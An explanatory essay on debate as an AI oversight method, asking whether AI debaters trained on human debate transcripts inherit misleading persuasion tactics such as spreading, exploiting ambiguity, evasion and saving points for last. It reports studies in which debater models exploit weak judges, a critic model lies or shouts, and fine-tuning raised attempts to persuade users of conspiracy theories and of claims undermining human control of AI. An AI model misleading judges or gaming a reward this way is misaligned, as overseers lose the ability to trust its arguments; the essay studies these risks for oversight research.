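# Do AI debaters inherit persuasion tactics from the human debaters they imitate?

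## What is debate training, and why start it from human debates?

In debate training, two AI models argue against each other in front of a judge, and the model that persuades the judge receives the reward. The judge may be a person or another model, and usually knows less than the debaters or reasons less well. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018) to address a problem of supervision. People can demonstrate simple tasks to a machine, and they can grade some tasks that they could not perform themselves, such as a simulated robot's backflip. But some answers are too complex for a person to grade unaided, because their flaws are too subtle to find. In a debate, a second AI system looks for those flaws, and finding them helps it win.

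A developer can start training a model to debate by having it imitate human debaters. But human debaters usually argue to win, so records of their debates contain persuasion tactics as well as sound arguments. A persuasion tactic is any way of arguing that raises the chance of winning, whether or not it helps the judge reach the truth.

### The debate game

In the 2018 debate game, two agents receive a question and each states an answer, possibly the same one. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge, who might be told to favour the agent who said the most useful true thing, reads the whole exchange and decides who won. The verdict becomes the reward, and the game is zero-sum, so one agent gains what the other loses. After training, the model can state its answer without a debate.

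Irving and colleagues base the method on the claim that in this game it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie". If they are right, an opponent can be expected to expose a lie, which makes honest argument the best strategy. In their example, two agents debate where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. A judge who stopped there would choose Bali because it sounds warmer. Alice then points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, which the judge had not considered. Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one agent has nothing left that could change the judge's mind. The judge can then decide from a single line of argument between two strong opponents, without surveying all the beaches, temperatures and prices.

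The argument has a formal version in complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. Let H be a judge with limited computing time, and let H(q, x) = 1 mean that the judge accepts statement x on question q. A lone agent wins if some acceptable statement exists: ∃x H(q, x) = 1. If Alice debates an opponent, Bob, she needs a statement that survives every reply y he could make: ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1. If the number of turns can grow in step with the size of the question, debate with perfect play can settle every problem in the class PSPACE. A judge who only checks a lone agent's statement can settle the problems in NP, a class that computer scientists believe is much smaller. The theorem assumes that the judge makes no errors. Misleading tactics work only on a judge who does make errors, so the theorem doesn't show how well they would work on a real one.

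The one machine experiment in the 2018 paper contained no language either. Two programs saw a handwritten digit and declared in advance which digit they would argue for, one true and one false. They then took turns revealing single pixels to an image classifier that served as judge. The classifier named the right digit 59.4% of the time from six random pixels, and chose the honest program's digit 88.9% of the time from six pixels revealed in a debate. A program can choose a pixel to mislead the judge, but a pixel has no tone or framing, and the programs found their moves by search, without human examples. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the announcement that accompanied the paper, said that the language models of the day were too weak to debate in words, and cautioned that training was not guaranteed to lead to correct statements.

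How well debate works depends heavily on the judge. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) suggests that debate would extend what a strong judge can do, but that a biased judge might reward arguments that feed the bias, in which case the best debater would be very misleading. The essay offers this as an intuition, without data. Later experiments have had mixed results. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) briefly reviews them and calls debate training promising, but says the exploitation of judges is still an open problem.

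Current versions of the game can look different from the original. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes training a Google DeepMind model on mathematics problems. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model does the grading, and reward hacking means earning reward by exploiting the grader's mistakes. One debater, Alice, writes a solution and the other, Bob, writes a critique. A weaker model then votes eight times on whether Alice is right. If six votes are in her favor, Alice receives a reward of 0.75 and Bob receives 0.25.

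Bob therefore gains whenever the judge rejects the solution, even a correct one. In the 2018 game, by contrast, no agent has to defend a falsehood, because each picks its own answer. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare Bob to a highly motivated defence attorney. They would still regard the protocol as working correctly if Bob lied, since they keep only Alice's first answer after training. On this view, a misleading critic does harm only if it makes Alice's training worse. Someone who wanted to use the debates themselves to inform a human decision would have to worry more about Bob's lies.

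### Learning by copying and learning by winning

A language model writes by repeatedly assigning probabilities to the next word or piece of a word. Imitation training adjusts those probabilities to fit human examples. If a human debater gave speech y at point x in a debate, training raises log π(y | x), where π is the model's policy, meaning its pattern of behaviour. Developers call this supervised fine-tuning when they do it on a chosen set of examples after general pretraining. Training does this whether or not the speech was true or won the debate, unless someone has selected the examples for truth or success.

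In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own speeches, each speech gets a numerical reward, and training makes high-scoring speeches more likely. A model trained by imitation says "my opponent never answered this point" about as often as human debaters did in similar positions. Reinforcement learning makes the model say it more often if speeches that contain it tend to win, and less often if they tend to lose. Whether the opponent actually answered the point affects the reward only if the judge notices.

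Self-play trains a model against copies of itself. Irving and colleagues saw this as a natural curriculum, in which an agent that starts out playing randomly only needs to beat another random agent, and each improvement on one side makes the task harder for the other. They also pointed to self-play's success in Go, chess and the video game Dota 2. In the mathematics debates of Kenton and colleagues, a single model plays both debaters, Alice and Bob, and learns from both roles at once.

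Go provides precedents for starting training with or without human examples. DeepMind's first AlphaGo began by imitating the moves of strong human players. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from random play and became stronger than the original.

### Why begin with human examples?

Debaters could in principle start from nothing too, but a debate needs a judge to decide who won, while in Go the rules determine the winner however badly both sides played. If two models with no grasp of argument debate each other, one of them will still win because the game is zero-sum. The verdict will be close to random, though, so the models will learn little from it. The natural curriculum only starts once the judge can tell a slightly better speech from a slightly worse one.

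The remedy, usually called bootstrapping, is to give the model some basic debating ability through imitation training before debate training begins. Even capable models can struggle when the judge provides a poor training signal. Kenton and colleagues found that a model could learn from ground-truth labels to write critiques that convince the judge, but only slowly. They suspect this was because the judge's decisions were too noisy and too hard to change.

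A further reason is readability. Reinforcement learning rewards a debater for winning the judge's verdict. If the judge is itself a model, a passage that no person would find meaningful could win if it happened to trigger a favourable verdict. A model that has imitated human debates at least starts with claims, reasons and replies that a human auditor can follow. Developers can add a KL penalty to keep the model close to its starting policy (its behaviour when debate training begins), but this preserves the bad parts of that policy as well as the good. The readability argument is plausible, but it is inferred from how the training works rather than measured.

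In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, a small open model, on transcripts of debates by humans and by GPT-4. They then trained it to win debates against itself.

Irving and colleagues had already briefly raised the possibility of adding human debating in their 2018 paper. Near the end, they compare debate with amplification, a related proposal in which a person splits a hard question into easier ones, a model answers those, and the person combines the results into an answer for the model to learn from. They write that training debaters on statements provided by humans could move debate closer to amplification, and that this would amount to "injecting demonstrations into RL". They made the remark to compare the two proposals, not to explain how to get weak debaters started, and it would be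 a stretch to treat it as an endorsement of tournament transcripts.

Models today arguably need far less bootstrapping than they did in 2018. *This House Debates AI* put Llama 3.1 405B, an off-the-shelf model from 2024, against 20 experienced human debaters in 100 Oxford-style debates of six turns each. Five raters scored every debate without knowing which side was the machine. The model won 51.2% of the debates and ranked sixth of the 21 debaters on average score. A model that good does not need to learn basic argument before a judge can tell its good speeches from its bad ones. In the set-up Kenton and colleagues describe, debate training starts from a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash that has already gone through supervised fine-tuning. The readability argument holds up better, since a model that argues well at the start may still become harder to follow once it is trained only to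 win.

Human debates can also be used to train a debater without having it copy speeches. In auxiliary prediction, the debater has the added training task of predicting what people do in a debate, such as how a judge will vote or what the other side will reply. A model might learn this way how people respond to arguments without taking on any one debater's manner. The 2018 paper proposes something similar to save human time, which is to train models to predict the human judge's reward and let them decide most debates. Arnesen and colleagues likewise fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo on human verdicts and used it as their judge. Both of these use the predictor in place of a human judge, whereas auxiliary prediction uses the prediction task to train the debater itself.

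### Where human debate text comes from

Tournaments are one source of human debates. In policy debate, an American format, competitors may prepare as much as they like before a round, and the strongest spend about ten weeks of the summer at camps, according to *The Wild World of Policy Debate*, a personal blog post. Debaters type during the round and often read their speeches off their computers. A tournament therefore leaves recordings as well as files containing prepared speeches and collections of quoted evidence for later rounds. Tournament debaters must also defend an assigned side whether or not it is correct, which the 2018 game does not require.

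Experiments on AI oversight produce another kind of transcript. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* proposed that researchers study debate before machines were ready for it, with people as both debaters and judge. In the designs it describes, the experimenter knows the right answer and one debater has to lie. The debaters also have to be skilled. If the experimenter picked them at random, honesty might win only because none of them could lie well, so the paper suggests letting debaters practise and favouring those who win more often. It also warns that subject experts may be skilled only at telling the truth. These requirements make sense for testing judges but are less attractive for training data, because better experiments produce transcripts with more skilled defences of false answers.

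Tournament debating can influence such transcripts too. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, a speaker recalls that researchers hired half of New York University's debate team for one set of human experiments. Arnesen and colleagues used human transcripts from a 2023 study with the same kind of task, in which a judge who cannot see a short story relies on debaters who can. The speaker was probably describing that study. If so, the habits of competitive debaters could have entered the training data even though the transcripts didn't come from tournaments.

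Models also absorb debate text from the web during pretraining, including debate transcripts, advice to debaters, courtroom argument and quarrels in comment sections. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* expresses the hope that developers could treat such text purely as information about the world and rely on human judgments to separate good patterns from bad. That separation is hard to maintain with debating, because a model that has learned how debaters talk may well talk that way when asked to debate. This influence remains even if a developer skips bootstrapping. When a fine-tuned debater uses a tournament tactic, one has to compare it with the version from before fine-tuning to find out whether the tactic came from the fine-tuning set or from pretraining.

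### What later training could do to inherited tactics

The worry is that an AI debater will start debate training already in the habit of using misleading tactics. Habit here means how often a model uses a tactic without being asked. This is separate from ability, since a capable model can write a misleading speech on request and still rarely write one unprompted.

Later training might amplify the habits a model inherits from human debaters. If the model already uses a tactic often, it will use it in many practice debates, and if the tactic fools the judge, each win makes the model use it more. Tactics the model rarely uses have fewer chances to be rewarded.

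Training might instead remove these tactics. In self-play, the opponent has learned from the same examples, so it is well placed to recognise them. If it learns to point a tactic out, and the judge takes this into account, the tactic starts to lose debates and the model stops using it. We should expect this if refuting a lie is easier than telling one.

The starting point may not matter, because enough reinforcement learning against the same judge could lead to the same behaviour from any start. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that their debater Bob began using bold type and capital letters and demanding that the judge find a catastrophic flaw. They mention no bootstrapping on human debates in describing the set-up. Their model had presumably read plenty of human argument in pretraining, so the case does not show that the reward alone produced this style. But if it did, a developer could remove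 every dubious speech from the human examples and still get a debater that argues this way.

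## What does competitive debate reward besides being right?

Competitive debate rewards persuading whoever decides the result, usually a judge and sometimes an audience. Organisers of international tournaments try to pick motions (the statements under debate) with reasonable arguments on both sides, so there is often no agreed answer to check the verdict against. Debaters can win with a true argument, but they can also win with one that the other side has no time to answer.

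### How the main formats work

American policy debate sets two teams of two against each other for about 90 minutes. The affirmative team defends a resolution announced in advance, and the negative team opposes it. Each debater gives two speeches. The first, a constructive, sets out arguments and lasts eight minutes in high school and nine in college. The second, a rebuttal, lasts five or six minutes and may only continue arguments that someone has already made. After each constructive, an opponent cross-examines the speaker for three minutes. The affirmative speaks first and last, but the negative gets two speeches in a row in the middle, so in a high-school round the next affirmative speaker has five minutes to answer thirteen minutes of argument.

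Lincoln-Douglas debate, another American format, is one-on-one and also has fixed speech times and a resolution announced in advance. A former Lincoln-Douglas debater who now works on AI debate says that years of competition have left both formats with hardly any rules besides the two sides, the speech times and the resolution, and that debaters often don't discuss the resolution at all.

Most international tournaments use the British Parliamentary format. Two teams of two speak for the motion (the proposition) and two speak against it (the opposition). The organisers assign sides and speaking order at random, and debaters get 15 minutes to prepare without research. After about an hour of debate, the judges rank the four teams and score each speaker. The rules give them a lot of discretion. One experienced debater and judge says an eloquent judge could plausibly justify a wide range of results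 in a close debate.

### Which tactics win, and why

Accounts of which tactics win come mostly from debaters, including former champions who now work on AI debate. The accounts describe what experienced people noticed, but nobody counted how often each tactic appeared or how many debates it won.

Competitive debate rewards speed because a faster speaker fits more arguments into the time limit, while the opponent gets no extra time to answer them. Many policy debaters read their speeches at about 300 words a minute, a practice they call spreading, so an eight-minute speech holds about 2,400 words. Parliamentary debaters have also used speed. One recalls that fast barrages of hard-to-follow arguments were in fashion in 2021 and 2022, and suspects that the pandemic caused this by making digital note-taking normal.

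Speed helps partly because, as Irving and colleagues point out, judges penalize competitive debaters who fail to respond to all of their opponent's arguments. The penalty makes some sense, since a debater who doesn't respond may have no answer, but the debater may also have run out of time. Suppose it takes ten seconds to claim that a policy would cause a recession and a minute to explain why it wouldn't. Twelve claims of that kind take two minutes to make and twelve minutes to answer, longer than any speech in policy debate. A team can therefore gain from weak arguments as long as they take less time to state than to refute.

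Debaters also dispute what the debate is about. In policy debate, the negative can argue that the affirmative's plan falls outside the resolution (topicality) or attack the assumptions behind the plan (a kritik). Either argument can win the round even if the plan would work. Some disputes over meaning are necessary, because two people can't settle whether a law restricts free speech if they mean different things by "free speech." But a former policy debater who otherwise recommends the format as a reference for AI debate calls the way policy debaters conduct these disputes ridiculous.

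Stock phrases spread in a similar way. Between 2019 and 2023, parliamentary debaters liked to call their reasons "structural", whether or not they were structural in the academic sense. A former champion who now works on AI debate says debaters misuse such buzzwords because judges reward them. Presumably judges had heard good arguments described as structural and began to treat the word as a sign of a good argument.

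Finally, a debater can save the best point for the last speech, when no opponent can reply. Former debaters call this sandbagging and describe it as a familiar problem.

The table below adds what each tactic would look like in a transcript. These traces are inferences from how the tactics work.

| Tactic | What rewards it | When it helps the judge find the truth | What trace it leaves in text |
|---|---|---|---|
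| Speaking very fast | A fixed time limit | When the extra arguments are relevant and the judge can follow them | Speed survives only as density: many claims, each with little explanation |
| Making more arguments than the opponent can answer | A penalty for unanswered arguments | When the opponent had time to answer and had nothing to say | Long numbered lists, and reminders that the other side "never responded" |
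| Disputing definitions and framing | A favourable definition can settle the debate before anyone discusses the facts | When the disagreement really depends on what a word means | Redefined terms, and announcements of what the debate is "really about" |
| Using stock phrases | Judges who take the phrase as a sign of good reasoning | When the label is accurate | The phrase itself, sometimes without the reasoning it promises |
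| Saving the best point for last | The opponent has no chance to reply | Rarely, unless the point answers something the opponent has only just said | New claims in the final speech |

### Rules that hold the tactics in check

Policy debate directly addresses sandbagging. The affirmative speaks last, but it can only develop arguments that the negative has already had a chance to answer, and judges know to ignore anything new. Cross-examination lets opponents press a speaker to clarify a vague claim or expose a bad citation.

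Policy debaters bring quoted evidence, which helps because their opponents can check it. British Parliamentary debaters mostly rely on what they already know, and an opponent who doubts a statistic can't look it up. In the New York University experiments described in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a stricter rule let debaters show the judge certified quotes from the hidden story.

None of this limits how many arguments a speaker can make, so the incentive for speed remains. Two former debaters who now work on AI debate think tournaments can teach researchers more about how debate fails than about its potential. The former policy debater partly disagrees, arguing that the rules have been refined over decades. Both views are compatible with the rules, which block some tactics well but don't restrict others.

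### How much does style decide?

Public debates offer a rough measure of what competitive debate rewards. In the Oxford-style debates run by Intelligence Squared U.S., panels of experts argue before a live audience that votes before and after, and the side that gains the most votes wins. Wang, Beauchamp and colleagues (2017) tried to predict the winners of 118 of these debates from their transcripts in *Winning on the Merits*.

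Their method first divides each debate into topics, about 14 on average. A debate on the death penalty might include a topic on the execution of innocent people. A statistical model then labels each topic strong or weak for each side. Nobody supplies the labels, so the model has to infer them from the language that surrounds each topic. Let h be one possible set of labels. Let Φ be a side's counts of linguistic features, such as pronouns, questions and emotional words, with separate counts for strong and weak topics. The weights w express how much each feature contributes to winning. The score for the side in favour is

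score(pro) = max over h of w · [Φ(pro, h) − Φ(con, h)].

For each side, the model searches for the labels that give that side its largest lead, then predicts that the side with the higher score will win.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on each of the 118 debates after training it on the other 117. It predicted the winner 73.7% of the time, compared with 66.1% for a model that used the same linguistic features without the topic strengths and 58.5% for one that used only applause and laughter. Always picking the side in favour would have scored about 51%, since that side won 60 of the debates. Language alone therefore predicts a good deal. Adding topic strengths raised the number of correct predictions by nine, but by only two when the model started from random labels.

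A topic is "strong" here if it is associated with winning votes, whether or not the arguments are true. To check the labels, the researchers asked three people who didn't know the results to rate topics from 20 debates. The raters judged 44.4% of the coherent topics strong for the winners and 30.1% strong for the losers. This suggests that better arguments tend to win, but the raters agreed only weakly with each other (0.32, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) and could have made the same mistakes as the audience.

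When the winners changed the subject, they were also more likely to move to a topic that was strong for them (61.4% of switches, compared with 53.6% for the losers). Debaters showed no sign of saving their best material for the end. Both sides used strong topics at a similar rate throughout, with a slight, statistically insignificant drop in the two-minute closing statements. Tournament judges may respond differently from a live audience, so these results are only a loose guide to what wins tournaments.

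### Do debaters come to believe their assigned side?

Defending an assigned side changes what debaters believe. In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021) surveyed 473 debaters at four British Parliamentary tournaments, covering 19 motions. Debaters answered one survey after their 15 minutes of preparation and another after the debate. The organisers assigned sides at random, so a systematic difference in belief between the two sides must come from the assignment.

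Debaters estimated how likely a factual statement was to be true. For a motion regretting freedom of movement in the EU, the statement was that more than 35% of UK respondents in a 2018 survey saw more disadvantages than advantages for the UK in the Schengen Area. Debaters also estimated how likely the proposition was to win most of the other debates on the same motion. Excluding their own debate separated their confidence in the case from their confidence in their own speaking. More accurate answers gave them a better chance of winning a cash prize.

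Before the debates began, proposition debaters gave facts that suited the proposition a probability 7.2 percentage points higher than opposition debaters did, and they rated the proposition's chances of winning 5.9 points higher. Listening to the other side for an hour did little to change this. The gap in factual beliefs fell to 5.1 points. Confidence was measured after the debate only at the two online tournaments, where the gap rose from 6.9 to 7.9 points. Neither change was statistically significant. A third measure, how debaters divided money between charities, showed no clear effect before the debate.

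Raising the prize from 5 to 50 euros made no clear difference. The gap in factual beliefs was about 4 points among debaters with more than the median experience and about 10 among the rest, but experience didn't narrow the gap in confidence. One cause seems to be lopsided preparation, since debaters thought of almost one more argument for their own side than for the other. The researchers estimate that this imbalance accounts for 14% of the gap in factual beliefs and 44% of the gap in confidence.

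Debaters may also be a little more likely to win when they believe their side. Those whose beliefs happened to match their assigned side received slightly higher speaker scores, but the result was only marginally significant (p < 0.10), and Schwardmann and colleagues say it needs confirmation.

These effects are modest, about a fifth of the average size in comparable laboratory studies, and most debaters probably still knew they were arguing an assigned side. But a speaker's conviction in a tournament is poor evidence that the speech is right, because some of that conviction may come from having been randomly assigned the side 15 minutes earlier.

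In the same study, debating seems to have weakened the biases people arrived with while leaving the bias from their assigned side in place. The researchers suggest that this is because debaters kept defending their assigned side throughout, and many of them were arguing against their own politics. Before the debates, debaters whose politics matched the proposition rated facts that suited it 4.6 points more likely than other debaters did. Afterwards the difference was 1.4 points and no longer statistically significant. At the online tournaments, debaters could also name more arguments for the other side, an average of 2.8 before the debate and 3.5 after it.

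### What happens when the game is meant to find the truth?

Some of the misleading tactics used in tournaments also appeared at OpenAI in late 2019, when researchers asked people to play a version of the AI debate game, so tournament culture may not be their only cause. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates on physics puzzles, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube containing an air bubble melts. One debater honestly defended the right answer, and the other tried to win with a wrong one. The judge knew less physics than either of them.

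The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after spending at most ten minutes on a debate. Early debates, in which people could write whatever they liked, didn't work reliably even when smart, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater ignored awkward questions, pretended not to understand them, or asked a new question in return. Debaters often repeated the most compelling part of their case in slightly different words, and the judge lost track of what remained unanswered. Some dishonest debaters broke the problem down in a misleading way and then made claims that were each true but together led to the wrong answer. This worked especially well if the honest debater only attacked that case and never presented their own.

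The researchers then made the debaters focus on one narrow claim at a time. Dishonest debaters responded by exploiting ambiguity. In one example, a debater argued that when air escapes from an iceberg floating in a tub, the iceberg sinks lower, its displacement increases and the water spills over. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice together with the air. The ice alone does displace more water, but the tub overflows only if the ice and air together displace more, and they don't. The debater could switch to whichever meaning survived the latest challenge, and the honest side had only 250 characters to explain the trick.

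To stop this, the team introduced a form of cross-examination that no tournament could offer. A debater may question a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate, which has no access to anything said since. If the copy gives a different meaning from the opponent's, the debater can show the judge the contradiction. Human players had to approximate the copies, for instance by replaying part of a debate. Barnes and colleagues report that the method seemed to help. They then turned to arguments so large that the honest debater knows they contain a mistake but can't find it. Barnes and Christiano call these obfuscated arguments in *Debate update*.

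This was exploratory work by a team that kept changing the rules, and it gives no figures for how often each tactic appeared or succeeded. But it suggests that evasion and misleading framing don't depend on tournament culture, since an assigned wrong answer, a fallible judge and limited space were enough to produce them. Speed and fashionable phrases may depend more on tournaments. In an interview with Daniel Filan on the AXRP podcast, Barnes said that the poor quality of human political debate shouldn't count too heavily against AI debate, because people had never tried very hard to design debates for truthfulness.

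### How the 2018 game differs from a tournament

Irving and colleagues saw that their game might be compared with competitive debate and pointed to two differences. The first is that neither debater has to lie. They didn't want to reward a player for fooling the judge, because that would explicitly train it to deceive. They also suggested telling the judge to punish a misleading statement once the other debater has exposed it, even if the original question then goes unanswered. The 2019 experiments deliberately dropped this first protection by making one person defend a wrong answer to test the rules.

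The second difference is that a debater in the 2018 game only has to refute one of the opponent's arguments. This keeps the debate to a single line of argument, as in the vacation example, and reverses the incentive to pile up arguments. A weak extra argument in a tournament takes a few seconds to make and longer to answer, whereas in the 2018 game it gives the opponent another chance to find a flaw and win.

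Judges may not find this rule natural. Suppose Bob makes one emotionally convincing point and one weaker point, and Alice shows that the weaker one was misleading. Irving and colleagues worry that the judge will be tempted to keep believing the convincing point, and they say judges may need explicit instructions. The rule also works badly for an argument built from several pieces of weak evidence, where one bad piece shouldn't defeat the whole argument. For such cases, they propose that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater overstated it. They add that people often struggle to judge probabilistic arguments, and that only experiments could show whether such debates work.

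A model that learned from tournament speeches to make as many arguments as possible would therefore be badly prepared for the 2018 game, but only if the judge enforced the one-flaw rule. If the judge counted unanswered points instead, the model could keep winning that way.

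## What does a model copy from a debate transcript?

A model that trains on debate transcripts learns to write the speech a human debater would probably have given at the same point in the debate. Let m be the motion, s the debater's assigned side, h the speeches so far and y the speech that came next. Imitation training raises

log π(y | m, s, h)

for every speech in the training set, where π is again the model's policy. Nothing in this expression depends on whether the speech is true. In debate training the judge can at least favour true statements, as Irving and colleagues intended, but imitation training has no judge.

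The training objective also seems likely to teach style faster than substance. Learning to number arguments helps the model predict speeches on almost any motion, while learning a statistic about fish stocks helps mainly with speeches about fishing. In a small set of transcripts, the model gets the most practice with patterns that recur across motions. This is an inference from the form of the objective, and measuring the size of the effect would take an experiment.

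### Half the speeches defend the wrong answer

Suppose a question has one right answer, as in most oversight experiments. One debater, chosen by coin flip, defends it, and the other defends a wrong answer. If each gives three speeches, a thousand debates produce 6,000 speeches, 3,000 of them for wrong answers.

Assigning sides by coin flip also removes any link between a debater's skill and the truth of the answer they defend, because the best debaters defend wrong answers as often as everyone else. If debaters chose their own sides, the better-informed ones might mostly choose the right answer, and the model could learn to associate well-organised speeches with true conclusions.

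If the prompt states the side, the best prediction for the wrong side is a typical human defence of the wrong answer. If the prompt leaves the side out, the best prediction for an opening speech is an even mixture of the two:

π(y | m) = ½ π(y | m, right side) + ½ π(y | m, wrong side).

A model that matched this mixture would defend the wrong answer half the time, even if it could work out the right one. Training on more transcripts would bring the model closer to the mixture but would not reduce the proportion of error in it.

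In an older form of the problem, models repeat falsehoods that people actually believe. In 2021 Lin, Hilton and Evans published TruthfulQA, a set of questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. They called a model's errors on these questions imitative falsehoods, because the model gives the answer that is likely in human text. The larger models they tested were generally less truthful, perhaps because they had learned the misconceptions more thoroughly.

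Size no longer seems to work against accuracy in this way once models have been through chat training. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims that models made while trying to change the political opinions of British adults. Larger models made a higher share of accurate claims when the chat training was the same, but size was a poor guide to accuracy among models trained by different developers. In one of the studies, more than 30% of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate, roughly the same as for an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama. Arguing about politics is a different task from answering trivia, so these results don't directly overturn the earlier one.

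Debate transcripts pose a harder problem than misconceptions, because a debater who defends the wrong answer may know it is wrong. A model could likewise argue for the wrong answer even when it can identify the right one, because a human in that position would have done so.

### Does the model learn a role or a general disposition?

In a training set of debate transcripts, every speaker argues an assigned side. A model could learn to argue one-sidedly only when someone gives it a side to defend, or to argue one-sidedly in general. Both fit the transcripts equally well, because the transcripts don't include how the same debaters would answer a friend's plain question.

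A model trained on debate transcripts might learn to argue one-sidedly only when the prompt mentions a side. If it has already trained as an assistant, it has seen many balanced answers, and it can fit the debates without changing how it responds to other prompts. But training adjusts parameters that the model also uses for everything else, so some of the debating behaviour could appear in its other answers.

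Chang, Ho and colleagues (2025) measured this kind of spillover in *Emergent Persuasion*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 1,014 arguments about harmless topics, after removing 280 deceptive arguments from the collection. Each prompt contained only a claim, and the model learned to respond with an argument. The researchers then had a simulated user express doubt about a new claim and checked whether the model tried to convince the user of it without being told to.

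After fine-tuning, the rate at which the model tried to persuade rose from 23% to 59% for conspiracy theories, from 25% to 33% for claims that would undermine human control of AI and similar safeguards, and from 59% to 72% for opinions on harmless matters. On controversial topics it barely changed (78% to 77%). None of the training arguments were deceptive or about harmful topics, so removing bad arguments from a training set doesn't guarantee that the model will persuade only for good causes.

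The experiment probably overstates how much a model trained on debate transcripts that name a side would try to persuade people outside a debate. The prompts Chang and colleagues used contained no instruction to argue, so nothing in them could have taught the model to persuade only when playing a role. They also tested only one small model and one dataset, and relied on another model to judge what counted as an attempt to persuade. A closer test would fine-tune a model on debates with the sides stated and then ask it ordinary questions.

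Other evidence suggests that models can at least argue for a side they don't agree with. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that models were most persuasive when the side they defended matched what the paper calls their beliefs, but that they could produce more elaborate and higher-quality arguments for the opposite side. A polished speech is therefore weak evidence of how the model would answer if it hadn't been assigned a side.

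### Knowledge, habit and the goal of winning

Saying that a model has "learned a tactic", such as falsely claiming that an opponent never answered a point, can mean several things. A model may be able to explain the tactic, recognise it in another speech or write an example on request, without being in the habit of using it. It has a goal of winning if it makes the false claim because it predicts that the judge will believe it, and would try something else on a judge who wouldn't.

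Imitation training most directly affects a model's habits, because it moves the frequency of each tactic towards the human frequency. The model also gains knowledge, although a large model probably acquired much of it in pretraining. It is much less clear whether imitation gives the model a goal of winning. Human debaters adapt to their judges, so the transcripts contain goal-directed behaviour, but a model could reproduce this by learning which speeches go with which judges, without working out what would win.

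A model that merely copies human habits should behave differently from one with a goal of winning when the judge is unlike any that human debaters have faced. Suppose a judge always votes against speeches with numbered lists. The first model would keep numbering its arguments, while the second would stop, provided it could infer the rule from earlier verdicts. The experimenter couldn't announce the rule, because a model that was only following instructions would also stop.

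A developer would need to treat a copied habit, a copied goal and copied knowledge differently. Training on different examples could weaken a habit of using certain tactics. It might do little about a goal of winning, because the model could find new tactics to replace the ones it lost. Knowledge of the tactics may be worth keeping, since a debater needs it to point them out when an opponent uses them.

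A model that wins an argument may not have planned how to win it. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), a persuader had to get a listener to choose a particular one of three policy proposals by revealing the right facts about them. In the first experiment, the listener was a simple program that changed its choice only if the new facts suited its assigned values, so rhetoric had no effect. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did very well when it could see the program's information and values. When it had to find these out by asking, it did no better than chance, whereas human persuaders did moderately well in both cases.

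Yet o3 outperformed the human persuaders when the listeners were people, although the difference was statistically significant only when the persuaders could see the listener's knowledge and values. Moore and colleagues conclude that a model can persuade people through rhetoric and similar means without reasoning explicitly about their minds. The study didn't involve models trained on debates, but they too might often win with tactics copied from people, without planning how to persuade a particular judge.

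### What happens if only winning speeches are kept?

An obvious refinement is to discard the losing speeches and imitate only the winners. Suppose that a tactic appears in 400 of 1,000 speeches and that 60% of those 400 win, which makes 240 winners. Of the other 600 speeches, 43.3% win, which makes 260. The training set now contains 500 winning speeches, and 240 of them, or 48%, use the tactic. In general,

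new share = old share × (win rate with the tactic ÷ overall win rate),

which here is 40% × (60 ÷ 50) = 48%.

This calculation doesn't depend on whether the tactic is honest. Its share would rise by the same amount whether the tactic was quoting a source accurately or quietly changing the meaning of a key term. The tactic also doesn't have to cause the wins. If good debaters happen to like a certain phrase, keeping the winners will make that phrase more common too.

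Selecting winning speeches favours the right answer to the extent that judges do. If judges are right in 70% of debates, then 70% of the winning speeches defend the right answer, compared with half of all speeches. The other 30% defend wrong answers, but only in debates where that defence succeeded. The model therefore sees fewer defences of wrong answers, and the ones it sees are more effective.

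Two persuasion experiments suggest that training a model to imitate successful persuasion has only a small effect on how persuasive it is. Hackenburg and colleagues fine-tuned Llama models on 9,270 highly persuasive conversations from their earlier experiments, in which AI models had talked with people about politics. This raised persuasion by 0.26 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, and raised the share of accurate claims by 4.89 points. Some of the conversations came from GPT-4o, so the Llama models may have picked up accuracy from a stronger model, though this is a guess. The result shows that imitating persuasive text need not make a model less accurate.

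*ToMAP* (Han, Liu and You, 2025) had small models try to persuade other models, then fine-tuned them on the conversations in which they succeeded. One model, Qwen2.5-3B, shifted its listeners' agreement by an average of 11.76 points before this training and 12.49 afterwards. The filter was lenient, since any shift in the intended direction counted as a success.

A model's habits can change even when its win rate rises only slightly. In the example above, if the two win rates didn't change, a model that used the tactic in 48% of its speeches would win 51.3% of the time, up from 50%. An experimenter could easily miss that 1.3-point gain, even though the tactic had become a fifth more common. To find out what a model copied, researchers have to count the tactics as well as the wins.

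### What does a model learn by predicting the judge?

Auxiliary prediction adds a second term to the training objective. If v is the judge's vote and T the full transcript, a developer can train the model to increase

log π(y | m, s, h) + λ log p(v | T),

where p is the model's prediction of the vote and λ sets how much the prediction task counts. To predict votes well, the model has to represent what sways judges, or at least what tends to accompany winning. A predictor might lean on an accompaniment such as applause, which carried some information about the results of the Intelligence Squared debates.

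Training a model to predict which speeches will win could teach it which tactics persuade without making it habitually use them, since predicting that a misleading speech will win doesn't directly train the model to write one. But unless the prompt marks the task as a forecast, predicting the other debater's next reply is the same objective as imitation, and it teaches the model to produce that reply.

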